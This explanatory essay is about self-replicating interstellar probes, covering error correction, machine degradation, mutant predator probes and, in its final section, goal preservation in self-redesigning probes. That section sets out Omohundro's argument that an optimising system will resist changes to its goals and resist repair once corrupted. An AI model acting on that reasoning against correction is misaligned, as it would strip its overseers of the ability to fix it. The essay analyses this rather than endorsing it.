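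Enforcement is much easier before the first launch, because the authorities have to watch launchers in only one planetary system. After that, a single unlicensed probe could undo their work unless a faster one overtook it. Alternatively, Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a single decision-maker could program the first wave of probes to stop others from building their own, whether or not later civilisations agreed with the policy.

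### Pure replicators that nobody wanted

A group in a hurry, perhaps because it feared a rival, might launch pure replicators as a temporary measure. Carrying a directive hardly slows a probe, but agreeing on one could take centuries. The group might therefore order its probes only to replicate and await instructions. If it died out before sending those instructions, and had included no fallback, the probes would go on copying themselves for no further purpose, even if none of them malfunctioned.

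The payload can also disappear later, through a copying error that spares the constructor or through competition that favours lineages with less to build.

Olson describes how expansion could begin by accident. Somebody switches on a self-improving AI with too few safeguards and a crude criterion such as "maximize performance", which gives it no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy. This AI is not a pure replicator, because it copies itself only as a means of meeting the criterion, but the difference would hardly matter to anyone else in its path.

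## Copying errors and how they are corrected

Copying can damage a lineage of probes in two ways. Errors can enter the stored description of the probe, and each probe then passes them on to its offspring. The machines that read the description can also be imprecise, so that a parent with an error-free description builds an offspring whose parts fit badly. Engineers have good methods for protecting stored data and can calculate how well those methods work. They know much less about how imprecision builds up over generations of machines that build other machines.

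### Protecting the description

Suppose that a probe's description is 10¹⁵ bits long, or 125 terabytes, and that each bit has a chance *p* of one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) of changing whenever a probe copies it. A single copy will then contain about 100,000 errors.

The simplest protection is to carry several copies and take a majority vote on every bit. With three copies, the vote fails only if two have the same bit wrong. There are three pairs, so the chance per bit is about 3*p*², and the expected number of errors in the whole description falls to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With five copies, three must be wrong, which can happen in ten ways, so the chance per bit is about 10*p*³ and the expected number of errors is 10⁻¹⁴. The extra copies weigh almost nothing, since 10¹⁵ bits stored in DNA would weigh less than two millionths of a gram.

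In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben recommend five copies for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five computers. They also cite the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives extreme radiation by keeping four to ten copies of its genome.

Error-correcting codes protect the description about as well as keeping three copies, with less storage. The Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the combination of failed checks shows which one, and the probe flips it back. The code fails only if at least two of the seven bits change, which would happen about 5 times in 100,000 replications. The description grows by 75% instead of tripling.

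Spacecraft already use a stronger code, called Reed-Solomon, which handles bits in groups of eight. In the standard version, each block has 223 data groups and 32 check groups, which add 14% to the storage needed. The decoder can repair up to 16 damaged groups per block, even if they are next to each other. At the error rate assumed here, the expected number of blocks beyond repair is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per replication, so some other kind of failure will almost certainly come first.

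The probe has to make these corrections often. If a lineage with three copies voted only once every 1,000 generations, each bit in each copy would by then have a one in ten million chance of being wrong, and about 30 errors would remain after the vote. Radiation damage also accumulates in memory that is inactive during a long flight, because nothing repairs it. If each bit had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping on the way to a distant galaxy, three copies would leave 30 million errors, and the probe would need 13 copies to bring the expected number of errors below one in a billion.

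A *checksum* detects errors without repairing them. It is a short number calculated from the whole description, and almost any change to the description changes it. Wiley, defending a suggestion of Tipler's, thinks that a simple checksum might be enough to prevent every mutant from ever operating. The parent would recalculate the number before switching on its offspring and scrap any that failed. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. With a checksum alone, the parent would scrap every offspring built from the description above, since each would have about 100,000 errors. After a vote among three copies, it would scrap only 3 in 100,000, which would hardly slow the expansion.

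### Faults that all the copies share

These calculations assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A fault in the checking device breaks that assumption. If the voting circuit misreads a bit and writes the wrong value into all five copies, the copies will agree, and later votes will reliably preserve the error.

If such a fault occurs in one replication in a trillion, the overall error rate is about the same, however many copies the probe carries. A flaw in the original design would also be in every copy, and a burst of radiation could damage all the copies at once if they were close together. The usual remedy is variety, as on the Shuttle, where four computers ran the same program and a fifth ran one written by a separate team. A probe could likewise use several checking devices of different designs, although the same parent would build them all with the same tools.

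Good correction can also hide a decline in the copying hardware. If the chance of an error per bit rose a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁷, a lineage that votes among five copies would still average only one error in 100,000 replications. Its probes would work normally but would have lost nearly all their margin of safety. They should count the errors they correct and treat a rising count as a fault in itself. Living cells illustrate the risk, since those with a broken gene for one kind of DNA repair mutate a hundred to a thousand times faster than normal, which can lead to cancer (Ellery, 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*).

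### One line of descent or every probe

A launcher that can tolerate some faulty sites needs much less protection against copying errors than one that wants no mutants anywhere. The table gives the expected number of errors for the 10¹⁵-bit description, assuming errors are independent and probes vote in every generation.

| Copies in the vote | One replication | A line of 1,000 generations | A line of a billion generations | 10²⁰ replications |
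|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.03 | 30,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00035 |

Five copies are enough to protect even a line of a billion generations, but they still allow about a million mutants among 10²⁰ probes. Seven copies would probably prevent all of them.

In theory, then, going from protecting one line of probes to preventing mutants anywhere takes only two more copies, but shared faults make it much harder. For a 99% chance that a line of 1,000 generations stays intact, the rate of uncorrected errors has to be below one in 100,000 replications. A launcher could check that by building a few hundred thousand probes. For a 99% chance of no mutants among 10²⁰ probes, the rate has to be below one in 10²² replications. Testing that would mean building at least 100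 times as many probes as the whole expansion needs, so the launcher would have to rely instead on its theory of how the checking devices can fail.

Ellery and Eiben aim for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit in a population of up to a million machines. They note that the right target depends on the length of the description. At that rate, the 9 × 10¹² bits that describe Freitas's ship and factory would contain an error in about one copy in 110, or about 9,000 machines in a million.

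Wiley is more optimistic because of how well computer memory already works. Each bit in a computer's main memory is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to keep rewriting it. Wiley says this happens thousands of times a second, though about 16 times is more typical for ordinary chips. Despite all this rewriting, hardly any errors escape both detection and correction.

The comparison with computer memory is reasonable in scale for one galaxy. Copying 10¹⁵ bits to each of 100 billion stars means copying 10²⁶ bits, and about 1.5 million computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each rewrite that many in a year. The 10²⁰ copies needed for the reachable universe would take a billion times as many computers. A more serious weakness is that people make memory chips in factories and throw away the bad ones, whereas a probe's machinery has to build its own successor.

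### Machines that build worse machines

Axel Kowald, who works on the biology of ageing, bases his argument in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* on this loop. He takes the idea from Leslie Orgel's 1963 theory of why cells age. Cells make proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, which are partly made of protein. A ribosome that makes mistakes therefore helps to build faulty ribosomes, which make more mistakes. In later mathematical models, the outcome depends on whether the ribosomes are more accurate than a critical level. If they are less accurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an *error catastrophe*. If they are more accurate, as they normally are in living cells, the error rate settles at a stable value.

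A probe's machines cut, weld, solder and weigh with limited accuracy, and they build the machines that will do these jobs in the next generation. The offspring don't inherit their parent's wear, but its blunt tools make their parts less accurate. Kowald stresses that this can happen without any bit changing in the probe's computers, so voting among copies of the description would not prevent it.

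His model has two equations. The first gives the probe's working condition *S* after *n* generations, where *q* is the share of function that survives each round of copying:

S(n) = qⁿ

The second gives the time needed to build the next generation:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here *k* sets the overall speed, and *S_d* is the condition at which replication stops altogether. Kowald assumes that each round loses 5% of function (*q* = 0.95), that replication stops at 10% (*S_d* = 0.1), and that the first round takes 500 years, which makes *k* equal to 425. The model then gives:

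| Generation | Working condition | Years to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

The expansion stops after 45 generations, at 225 light years, but it slows down long before then. Probes that fly in 5-light-year hops at 1% of the speed of light take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100. Without the deterioration, they would cover all 225 light years in 45,000 years.

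Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids eventual breakdown, but argues that they would not want to. If the machines are too inaccurate, they cannot finish even one working copy. If they are extremely accurate, they replicate slowly, because they reject many parts and have to build extra machinery to check them. Replication is fastest somewhere in between. Because Kowald expects builders to want quick results from nearby stars, he concludes that they will choose an accuracy below the critical level, and that an optimal design will therefore always break down eventually.

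Kowald explicitly assumes that builders have finite lives and limited resources. Both assumptions are plausible, but his conclusion needs two more. The first is that the copying accuracy at which probes spread fastest lies below the critical level, which he supports with a sketched curve rather than a derivation. The second is that every builder cares only about nearby stars, since one that wanted to go farther could devote more resources to accuracy.

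His own numbers suggest that many would. If perfect accuracy doubled the replication time to 1,000 years, a perfect lineage would reach 50 light years in 15,000 years, compared with about 11,600 for the deteriorating one. Reaching 100 light years would take them almost the same time, 30,000 and 29,000 years respectively. Reaching 200 would take the perfect lineage 60,000 years and the deteriorating one 143,000. Even an impatient builder should therefore prefer the accurate probe if it wants to explore much beyond 100 light years.

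The equations also leave out the stable outcome that the ribosome models allow, because *S* shrinks to zero for any *q* below 1. Kowald acknowledges this and defends the model as an illustration of what happens below the critical level, but it cannot show that probes will be below that level.

Even with high fan-out, which puts every star two or three generations from home, the machinery at each site may go through dozens of rounds of building. If only the generations between stars counted, the model would hardly affect the plan. Even if each generation lost half the probe's function, 12.5% would remain after three, just above the point of failure. But a 30-gram replicator that turns half of Mercury into solar collectors increases its mass by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁴, or 82 doublings. Most of that mass would be collectors that build nothing. If only a millionth of it were machines that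 build other machines, reaching that amount would still take about 62 doublings, more than the 45 rounds after which Kowald's expansion ends.

### Calibration against physical standards

Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes and limits on the number of generations would keep the description intact and so prevent the catastrophe. This doesn't answer Kowald's argument, because his probes fail even with their descriptions intact. Ellery also argues that precise measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacturing, which does address the problem.

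If each machine copied its parent's measuring rod, the errors would accumulate. A rod that gained one micrometre with each copy would be a millimetre too long after 1,000 generations. A probe can avoid this if the description states length as a number of wavelengths of light from a particular kind of atom, because those atoms emit the same light at every star. Each generation still makes an error of about a micrometre, but the errors do not add up. Atoms can also provide a standard of time, and the melting points of pure metals can provide a standard of temperature.

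Tools can produce surfaces more accurate than their own. Machinists make flat plates by grinding three against each other in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one is hollow and the other bulges, but three can all fit each other only if they are flat.

A small change to Kowald's model shows how much this could help. Suppose that each generation still loses 5% of its function but that calibration then makes up a fraction *r* of the total shortfall from perfect condition:

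S(n + 1) = qS(n) + r[1 − qS(n)]

If *r* is a tenth, the probe's condition settles at 69% and replication takes about 720 years in every later generation. Calibration has to make up only about 0.6% of the shortfall in each generation to keep the probe's condition above the point of failure forever.

This version is too optimistic because it assumes that a badly degraded machine can calibrate itself as well as a new one. A probe whose instruments no longer worked could not recover anything, so there would again be a critical level below which the lineage collapsed. Some qualities, such as the cleanliness of a chip factory or the absence of tiny cracks, also have no simple natural standard. A parent would have to test finished parts and reject the bad ones, which would take the extra time that Kowald describes. Freitas and Merkle expect any replicator to wear out after a finite number of replications,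 but that does not end the lineage if its offspring start out in good condition.

Kowald has found a real danger that protecting the data does not remove, but he has not shown that it stops every civilisation's probes. Before launching probes, a civilisation could test for it by letting machines build machines at home for a few dozen generations and measuring whether the later ones were worse.

### The error threshold

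In a large population of replicators, selection can also remove damaged descriptions, provided that copying is accurate enough. In the 1970s the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate it has to be. Suppose that a description has *L* bits, each with a chance *u* of changing when a probe copies it. The chance that a whole copy is free of errors is about e^(−uL), a formula that Ellery and Eiben also give for the genomes of organisms. If an intact probe leaves *σ* times as many offspring as a damaged one, the intact version persists only if:

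σe^(−uL) > 1, or uL < ln σ

If intact probes leave twice as many offspring as damaged ones, *uL* has to be below 0.69, so a description of 10¹⁵ bits needs an error rate below 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit. The uncorrected rate of 10⁻¹⁰ is more than 100,000 times too high, and the original description would soon disappear from the population. A vote among three copies reduces the rate to 3 × 10⁻²⁰, well below the threshold.

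This collapse of information is also called an error catastrophe, but Kowald's error catastrophe concerns machinery. Selection has little effect in a plan with only two or three rounds of copying, so the designer has to rely on error correction.

Selection cannot protect a payload if damage to it has no effect on replication. Intact and damaged probes then leave the same number of offspring, so *σ* is 1, ln *σ* is zero, and any error rate above zero is too high. If the payload slows replication, *σ* is below 1, and selection favours the probes that have lost it.

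### Why the payload is exposed

Von Neumann described the same asymmetry in 1948, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He thought mutations would be lethal "as a rule", but wrote that a mutation in the part of the description that specifies the extra product F "is not lethal". He compared this to the typical non-lethal mutation in an organism.

He was more specific in his lectures the following year. A random change in the working machinery, A, B or C, usually prevents the machine from fully reproducing. If the change is in the description of A, B or C, the parent can still build an offspring, but the offspring is sterile. If the change is in the description of the extra product, the offspring reproduces normally and passes the change on.

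His wording allows for exceptions, and a well-built probe might have many. Yeast cells can survive losing any one of about four-fifths of their genes. A replicator with spare parts and alternative ways of doing each job could also survive a good deal of damage and pass it on. Making the replicator more robust therefore makes a fault less likely to end the line.

Errors in the payload can also interfere with replication. If an instruction to build one telescope became an instruction to build a billion, the probe might never build its successors. The damaged payloads most likely to spread are those that do little or nothing, so random errors tend to turn a probe with a purpose into one that only replicates.

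Without correction, a directive of one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, would pick up 0.8 errors per generation on average. It would have a 45% chance of surviving one generation unchanged and a 0.03% chance of surviving ten. With a vote among three copies, the chance of any error in 1,000 generations falls to about one in four million.

A directive also takes little extra storage to protect because it is so short. Carrying 100 extra copies of the gigabyte would add less than 0.1% to the 10¹⁵-bit description. The copies would not protect against a fault they all shared, and such a fault in a payload could go unnoticed indefinitely because the probes would keep working.

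A designer can guard against damage to the directive by making replication depend on it. If the parent's checksum covers the directive as well as the replicator, damage to the directive stops the offspring from starting. A stricter version would encrypt the replicator's plans with a key that the probe calculates from the directive. Changing one bit of the directive would then give the wrong key, and the probe would be unable to read its plans. Ellery and Eiben discuss a similar aim, a design so brittle that every mutation stops the machine from working.

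Tying the two together makes the replicator more fragile, but with good error correction the launcher would lose few probes. The main limitation is that these measures protect only the text of the directive, so a probe could still ignore it or come to interpret it differently.

### Limits on the number of generations

A designer who doubts that error correction will keep working can also limit the number of generations. Human cells have such a limit. Each time a cell divides, the caps at the ends of its chromosomes, called telomeres, lose 50 to 200 DNA letters. After about 50 divisions the telomeres are too short, and the cell stops dividing. Ellery and Eiben propose that self-replicating machines carry a similar counter and protect it by voting. Their other safeguards include withholding salt, which the lunar factories would need from Earth. Ellery later listed safeguards from that work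 and noted that only error correction among them would suit an interstellar probe.

He also found that counters are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway". Cells can rebuild their telomeres with the enzyme telomerase, which is inactive in most healthy tissue. It is active again in 85 to 90% of human tumours, and most of the rest lengthen their telomeres in another way.

A probe's counter has the same weakness as a payload, since the probe can copy itself without it. Selection favours a broken counter because a probe with one still reproduces, and continues after probes with working counters have stopped. The designer could make replication depend on a valid count, as with the directive, but the device that checks the count could fail too.

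The value of a counter also depends on the route. If every star is at most three generations from home, the designer can set the limit at three, and a mutant whose counter still works has at most two rounds of copying left. Barlow's route across the galaxy needs a limit of about 1,000, so a mutant that appeared in the tenth generation could go on copying itself for about another 990 generations.

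## Mutant probes that multiply or prey on others

An error that escapes correction could produce a mutant probe that can still reproduce. If the mutant has lost a limit on copying, it might use up the material of whole star systems. If it can no longer tell other probes from raw material, it might take them apart for their metal. Astronomers have debated both dangers since the early 1980s, mainly to explain why we see no alien probes. Anyone launching probes would worry instead about whether the original purpose would survive the mutants.

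### Runaway growth

Tipler estimated in 1980 that one civilisation's self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that prudent civilisations would not build them. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) reports that they thought the probes were too much like viruses, a danger to their makers and to everyone they met, and argued that such probes should already have consumed a huge share of the galaxy's raw material.

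A launcher can tell unmutated probes when to stop reproducing, so the argument depends largely on mutation. Wiley describes the fear of a mutant that overcomes every limit on its reproduction and spreads like a cancer until it has turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes. Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did, but even a slow machine could do great damage. Freitas's SEED package, which doubles its mass about every 52 years, could in principle convert the whole asteroid belt, about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, in 2,700 years. A shortage of molybdenum would probably stop it much sooner, unless the mutants could do without the metal.

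Tipler had already conceded in his 1980 paper that mutation was dangerous, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions that make any mutant nonviable. Wiley's checksum relies on the same idea. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler points out that senders also lose control of a radio signal, since they cannot know what its recipients will do with it. He regards intelligent probes as our "mind children", and notes that nobody can control their distant biological descendants either.

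The comparison with radio is weak, because a signal does nothing until somebody receives it and acts on it. The comparison with descendants is better, but it shows how much the two sides disagreed. In the same paper, Tipler expects intelligent life to devour all the matter in its domain "as a horde of locusts", and argues that any ultimate limit would doom it to extinction. He therefore regards a consumed galaxy, the catastrophe for Sagan and Newman, as the normal outcome of expansion.

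Wiley thinks the two sides also had different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman pictured a reckless civilisation, slightly more advanced than ours, adding self-replication to an otherwise simple probe. Tipler's supporters pictured a brilliant probe that would notice if one of its offspring were badly abnormal. Wiley suggests that if we cannot imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning into a galactic cancer, we should not expect advanced probes to become one.

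His test assumes that the probe's judgement stays intact, but a mutation might damage that judgement. The test also doesn't rule out a reckless civilisation. A society could well learn to build a simple replicator before it learns to build a wise one, and the simple one might be enough to start an expansion.

Sagan and Newman's case is a strong warning, but it explains the empty sky only if everyone shares the same motives, an assumption Armstrong and Sandberg reject. Forgan's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) adds that with advanced enough technology, a handful of people could build the probes despite a ban.

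In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) re-examines the claim, made in several earlier papers, that probes must fail after some number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the industrial seed a probe needs, and the motives of the launchers and the machines. He concludes that self-replicating probes are likely to emerge naturally from interstellar exploration and, given favourable initial conditions, may spread freely across the galaxy. He thinks their absence from the Solar System suggests that industrial civilisations are rare, but leaves room for one or a very few.

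### Probes that eat probes

Mutants might also limit the expansion by attacking other probes. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested this in "Extraterrestrial intelligence", a letter published in *Physics Today* in 1982. They argued that the probes' mechanism for recognising their siblings would eventually break down, and some would start to "cannibalize" the others as a rich and accessible source of materials. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand developed the idea in 2005, and later writers usually credit them with it.

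A finished probe would make good prey because its metals are already refined. In Freitas's design, a ship takes 500 years to build, and the factory would process about 61 billion tonnes of ore if it ran at the planned rate for that whole time. A mutant could get the same metals by dismantling the ship.

Wiley objects that predators would find it very hard to chase their prey between the stars. Animals rest, feed and wander, but probes at the frontier keep moving outwards at top speed, and a predator that stops at a star to replicate loses as much time as its prey. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* repeats the point that mutants with the same maximum speed as normal probes would struggle to catch them. A predator that replicated less often could get closer to its prey, but only in one direction.

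Predators could still keep probes out of part of the galaxy. If one arises at one edge of the settled region, it may block probes from the region beyond it, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. Enough predators on all sides could confine the expansion. Wiley doubts that mutations would be common enough for this, and notes that the probes of several civilisations could fill the gaps.

His argument applies much better to the frontier than to the settled region behind it. Suppose a predator appears at a star 1,000 years after the first probes arrived, and its descendants advance as fast as the frontier. They will never catch the frontier, but they will eventually reach every settled star, at least 1,000 years after the original probes did. A telescope could finish its survey in that time, but a directive to save resources for the distant future would fail. Predators can therefore most easily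 catch the probes that stay at a star to carry out a purpose.

### Predators and prey on 500 stars

Forgan modelled what happens when predators and prey share the same stars. He placed 500 stars between 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the galaxy's centre and linked them with the shortest network that has no loops. Each star has *R* prey and *P* predators, both in thousands, and time is in millions of years. The numbers change according to a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals:

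dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP − O_R + I_R

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P − O_P + I_P

Here *b_R* is the rate at which prey replicate when material is plentiful, and *K* is the largest number of prey that one star can support. *d_R* is the rate at which predators destroy prey, *b_P* is the rate at which they turn prey into more predators, and *d_P* is the rate at which predators break down. *O* is the number of probes leaving for neighbouring stars, and *I* is the number arriving from them. *O* rises with the local population and the probes' speed, and falls with distance.

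Forgan first tested the equations on a single isolated star, with *b_R* = 0.6, *d_R* = 1.333, and *b_P* and *d_P* both equal to 1. With no limit on prey, the populations rose and fell forever in a cycle of 8.6 million years. Predators multiplied until prey were scarce, then starved, which let the prey recover. When he set *K* to 20, meaning 20,000 prey, the swings died down to an equilibrium. Setting both rates of change to zero gives its position:

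R = d_P/b_P

P = (b_R/d_R)(1 − R/K)

With Forgan's values, that comes to 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. Predators survive only if *K* is greater than *d_P/b_P*. Otherwise, even a full population of prey cannot feed them, so they die out and the prey fill the star system.

He then released both kinds of probe at one star and let them spread through the network.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
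| Nothing, with the same values at every star | The swings die down to an equilibrium |
| A millionth as much travel between stars | Nearly the same equilibrium, after 200 to 400 million years |
| Prey growth rate, from star to star | The total keeps oscillating, mainly over 8.77 million years |
| Limit on prey, from star to star | The total makes smaller oscillations with no clear period |
| Rate of departure, from star to star | Predators and prey cycle over different periods at each star, but over the same period across the network |

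Many prey survived in every run. Forgan concludes that predators would not make probes rare enough to explain why we see none.

That conclusion is sound for an astronomer, since 1,000 probes around every star should still be noticeable. It is much less comforting for whoever launched the probes, because the mutant predators have cut the number of prey around each star by 95%, from 20,000 to 1,000. Faster replication would not help, because the extra prey would only feed more predators, which is why *b_R* does not appear in the formula for the surviving prey.

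The model also applies only where each star has many probes. If an expansion leaves one replicator per star, a single predator could wipe out the local prey by chance, and equations for average populations cannot represent this. Forgan acknowledges that he held the stars still and assumed that raw material never runs out. He also left out predation among predators, which might let the prey recover.

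### Mutants that replace the originals

Forgan's predators can get raw materials only by consuming other probes. A mutant could instead prey on probes and keep its ability to mine asteroids, so it would still have raw materials when its prey ran out.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka–Volterra models for extraterrestrial self-replicating probes*, revisited the problem with equations they considered more realistic. They found that mutants would drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy. Predation would therefore reduce the total number of probes even less than Forgan thought.

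A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Let both kinds of probe mine at the same rate *b* and share the same limit *K*, and let every original that a mutant eats yield one new mutant:

dR/dt = bR[1 − (R + P)/K] − dRP

dP/dt = bP[1 − (R + P)/K] + dRP

Mining benefits originals and mutants equally, so only predation makes their growth rates differ. The growth rate per mutant exceeds the growth rate per original by *d*(*R* + *P*), which is always positive. The originals' share therefore falls until none remain, while the total settles at *K*, as it would without mutants. With Forgan's values for the predation rate and the limit, the descendants of one mutant among 20,000 probes would be in the majority after about 370,000 years.

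Someone who launched probes only to replicate might not mind predatory mutants, because the mutants would go on spreading. A launcher with a further purpose, such as building telescopes at other stars, might still achieve it if the mutation damaged only the probes' ability to recognize their siblings and left their directive intact. The purpose would be lost if the successful mutants also lacked the directive, or if predation destroyed something that could not be rebuilt, such as an archive or a population of minds.

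### Recognition and self-destruction

The obvious protection is for probes to check whether another machine is one of their own kind before taking it apart. If they demand an exact match, a single harmless change is enough for a probe to be treated as prey by its own kind. The check therefore has to tolerate some differences, but this allows gradual drift.

Suppose probes accept others whose designs differ from their own by up to 100 bits, and each line of descent gains one uncorrected change per generation. Every probe would recognise its parent, but two lines that separated 50 generations ago would differ by 100 bits, and a few generations later they would treat each other as raw material. At the error rate assumed earlier, voting among three copies of the description would delay this for more than a million generations. It would also help if probes compared strangers with a stored copy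 of the original design instead of their own current design, provided the stored copy did not change.

A designer might go further and program a probe to stop replicating once it no longer recognises its progenitors as its own kind. Chen and colleagues advise against this rule, though they acknowledge that their advice seems counterintuitive. The advice makes sense for a launcher who mainly wants the galaxy explored, because mutants that keep replicating can continue the exploration. The rule would also halt harmless variants along with dangerous ones, leaving less competition for any variants that did not follow it.

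The advice is much less attractive to a launcher who cares about the directive, since such a launcher may prefer an idle probe to an active one with unknown aims. With the stopping rule, a cannibal can multiply only if both recognition and the rule itself fail. If each fails independently once in a billion replications, both will fail in the same copy only once in 10¹⁸ replications.

However, a broken stopping rule has no effect until a probe needs it, so parents can pass the fault to their offspring unnoticed. After 1,000 generations, about one line in a million would have lost the rule, and the chance that the next copy has both faults would be 1,000 times higher than at the start. A parent could reduce this risk by testing the rule in every new probe, for instance by showing the probe a false progenitor, and scrapping any probe that failed to stop.

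Selection favours probes that have lost the ability to self-destruct, just as it favours those with broken generation counters. A faulty probe may also judge itself with a faulty test. If parents inspect their offspring instead, a mutant parent may approve offspring that share its defect.

The designer could have neighbouring probes destroy any machine that fails inspection, but every healthy probe would then need the ability to destroy others. Only its stored record of what a healthy probe looks like would keep it from attacking them. If that record were corrupted in one probe in a billion, a galaxy with 100 billion probes would contain about 100 that classified all the healthy ones as defective.

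### Prey that can fight back

The population models assume that probes meet at random and never change their behaviour. Wiley objects to the assumption that predators always kill and prey cannot defend themselves. In Forgan's equations, if prey repelled half of all attacks, *d_R* and *b_P* would both halve, and the number of surviving prey would double to 2,000 per star. If prey repelled more than 95% of attacks, the predators would die out.

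Probes could also warn one another by radio. A message crosses 10 light years in 10 years, while a predator travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100, so its next targets would have 90 years to prepare. They could arm themselves, hide, or dismantle whatever the predator was looking for.

But a mutant might keep its intelligence too. It could attack newly landed probes before they had built any defences, or cooperate with other predators. It could also imitate the signals probes use to recognise their siblings, much as a cuckoo's egg resembles its host's eggs.

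## Keeping goals in probes that learn and redesign themselves

*Goal preservation* means that later generations of probes pursue the same goals as the first, except for changes that are acceptable under those goals. A perfect copy of the directive achieves this only if the machinery that interprets and acts on it also keeps working in the same way. A probe that has to build industry in an unfamiliar star system is unlikely to be able to keep all of that machinery fixed.

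Armstrong and Sandberg expect their replicator to land on an asteroid, extract what it needs from the rock and build many kinds of machine, including other constructors that "need not be identical" to itself. To do this it must learn and plan, and it may also improve its own design. Suppose its directive is to keep most of the system's metal for people who will arrive later. If it meets minds that run on computers, it will have to decide from what it has learned whether they are people. It may plan to protect the metal by destroying every ship that approaches, including the ones that carry the people. It may also rewrite its planner to run faster and accidentally introduce a slight preference for early results. A planner that values each year 1% less than the year before would value metal saved for 10,000 years at less than 10⁻⁴³ of its present value. A checksum of the directive would detect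 none of these problems.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

A probe that understood its own goals might prevent such changes itself. The best-known argument for this comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions open to it.
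3. Such a change affects everything it does afterwards, so a system with a new goal will work for the new goal.
4. The system evaluates the change beforehand, using the goal it has now.
5. By that standard, a future spent on some other goal almost always looks bad.
6. The system will therefore avoid changing its goal and try to stop anyone else from changing it.

His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would stop collecting books and start destroying them, so before the change it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away.

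In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro allows three exceptions, in which a system may change its own goals. A goal may refer to its own stored form, as when a system wants the goal in its memory to have the value zero. A goal may take up so much storage that the system deletes parts it never expects to need. A system in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for revenge, because a rival that can inspect its goals will then believe its threats. He credits this last case to Shulman.

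A directive weighs only trillionths of a gram, so storing it hardly matters, but a desire for revenge could matter a good deal. A settler that threatens to burn its own system if attacked is more convincing if it really wants to do so. Adopting that desire serves the settler's original goal, so the change still counts as goal preservation. However, its descendants might still want revenge after the last rival is gone.

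Step 1 excludes probes that only follow fixed instructions, since they never compare one future with another. According to the argument, probes that optimise something have a motive to keep whatever goal they have at the time. So if a bad redesign has already corrupted a probe's goal, the probe will resist attempts to repair it.

Omohundro also expects such systems to turn vague goals into an explicit utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and a system that examined itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. But removing them means deciding which preference to change. A probe that clarified a loosely worded directive to make the goal safe could therefore change the goal.

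### Why the motive may not be enough

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that agents have this motive, but in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* he gives several reasons for doubting that they can act on it successfully.

A system's goals may not be stored in any single place. Human brains consist of competing impulses, and economies have no overall utility function. Tomasik quotes Hanson's view that in larger systems "a great many diverse parts" influence what happens. A replicator that grows into a planet-wide industry could also lack a single goal if its miners, planners and launch crews each optimised something slightly different. The researcher Paul Christiano, whom Tomasik also quotes, points out that an owner can design an AI to specification, which avoids most of the trouble people have with employees who have their own aims.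 This should help a probe that staffs its factories with copies of one mind, at least until the copies start learning different things.

Tomasik also notes that digital minds are easy to edit. Human values have been somewhat stable because human brains are similar and evolve slowly, whereas a computer's goals and architecture can change completely in a short time. Easy editing also makes repair possible, and Assadi suggests that somebody could reset an AI to an earlier state if its goals drift. Easy editing therefore favours whoever controls it, and a probe on a distant asteroid controls its own editing.

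His remaining objections concern self-improvement. A less intelligent system may be unable to verify a more intelligent one, especially if the successor is a learned network that nobody can interpret. Competition also favors systems that improve themselves quickly without checking, and their advantage is larger when generations are shorter. If every probe spent ten years checking its successor, Barlow's slow probes, which take about 11,000 years per generation, would lose less than 0.1% of their speed. The same check would lengthen Hanson's 143-year generations by 7%, enough for those probes to lose the frontier to competitors that skip it.

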